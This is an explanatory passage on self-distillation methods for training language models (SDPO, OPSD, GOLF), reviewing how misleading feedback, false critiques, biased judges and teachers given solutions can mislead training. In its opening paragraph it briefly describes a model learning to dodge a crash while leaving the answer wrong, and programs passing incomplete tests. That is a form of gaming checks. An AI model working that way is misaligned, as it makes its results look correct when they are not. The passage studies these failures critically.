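DistIL's guarantee holds only if the feedback makes the teacher at least as good as the student on average. Error messages usually meet this condition, but they describe a symptom and may not identify its cause. If line 10 wrongly sets a variable to zero, the program may not crash until it divides by that variable on line 73. A model that reads the message might learn to skip the division, which would prevent the crash but leave the answer wrong. Incomplete tests can also mislead the model, because SDPO labels a program that passes them as a correct solution even if it would fail on other inputs.

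Critiques written by a model can be false, and some methods handle this better than others. SDPO has no protection beyond the model's own judgement, since its advantages depend only on how the feedback changes the probabilities. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not learn from uninformative or misleading feedback. When Song and colleagues train on revisions, the reward provides a check. If one in four first attempts was correct and a false critique leads to a wrong revision, the revision gets an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 and becomes less likely. Their other method has no such check, so it trains the model to reproduce false critiques as readily as true ones.

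GOLF adds only successful versions to the group. In mathematics, where a program checks the final answer, this filters out many bad critiques. The critic in those experiments could also see the correct answers. On chat tasks, one model both writes the critiques and decides which answers succeed. If that model is biased towards long answers, its critiques and verdicts will both favour them. Huang and colleagues warn that training may reinforce such biases.

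### Failures reported since

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) retests SDPO and a related method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), on programming, science, tool use and mathematics. OPSD usually shows the teacher a worked solution instead of an error message. The paper finds that the reported gains do not consistently carry over to unseen problems, and attributes the gains largely to overfitting and to the transfer of reasoning habits the models already had. The updates also pointed in a rather different direction from those that would directly raise the expected reward, which fits Agrawal and colleagues' first criticism.

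This is the most serious challenge to SDPO's programming result, because that result came from problems the model had trained on. The science experiments used separate test questions, but these came from the same tasks as the training questions.

Other studies have found that a teacher given the solution can discourage useful self-checking in the student. A model solving a hard problem often writes "Wait" and goes back over its work, but a teacher that has the solution doesn't need to. If the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.3 at some point and the teacher gives it 0.03, the token gets an advantage of log(0.03/0.3) = −2.3. This trains the student to continue without checking, although it won't have the solution at test time.

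*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that this kind of feedback can make models that reason at length worse at searching for a solution. It also cites work by Kim and colleagues that links such failures to a loss of expressed uncertainty. A later audit, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), describes findings that the damage is greater when the teacher is given a full solution rather than only the final answer.

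These findings change how one might read an early success of SDPO. Its answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, which Hübotter and colleagues saw as a sign of more efficient reasoning. In their example, a chemistry question about how a molecule divides between octanol and water, GRPO gave a wrong answer that used 5,549 tokens and contained "Wait" 25 times, while SDPO answered correctly in 764 tokens. Cutting this circular reasoning is an improvement, but the same training signal could also remove the rechecking that catches real mistakes.

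The damage may be smaller when the teacher is given an error message rather than a solution. If the message reports only a division by zero on line 73, the teacher still has to find the answer, so checking its work remains of some use. However, SDPO's standard prompt replaces the error message with a successful answer as soon as the model produces one.
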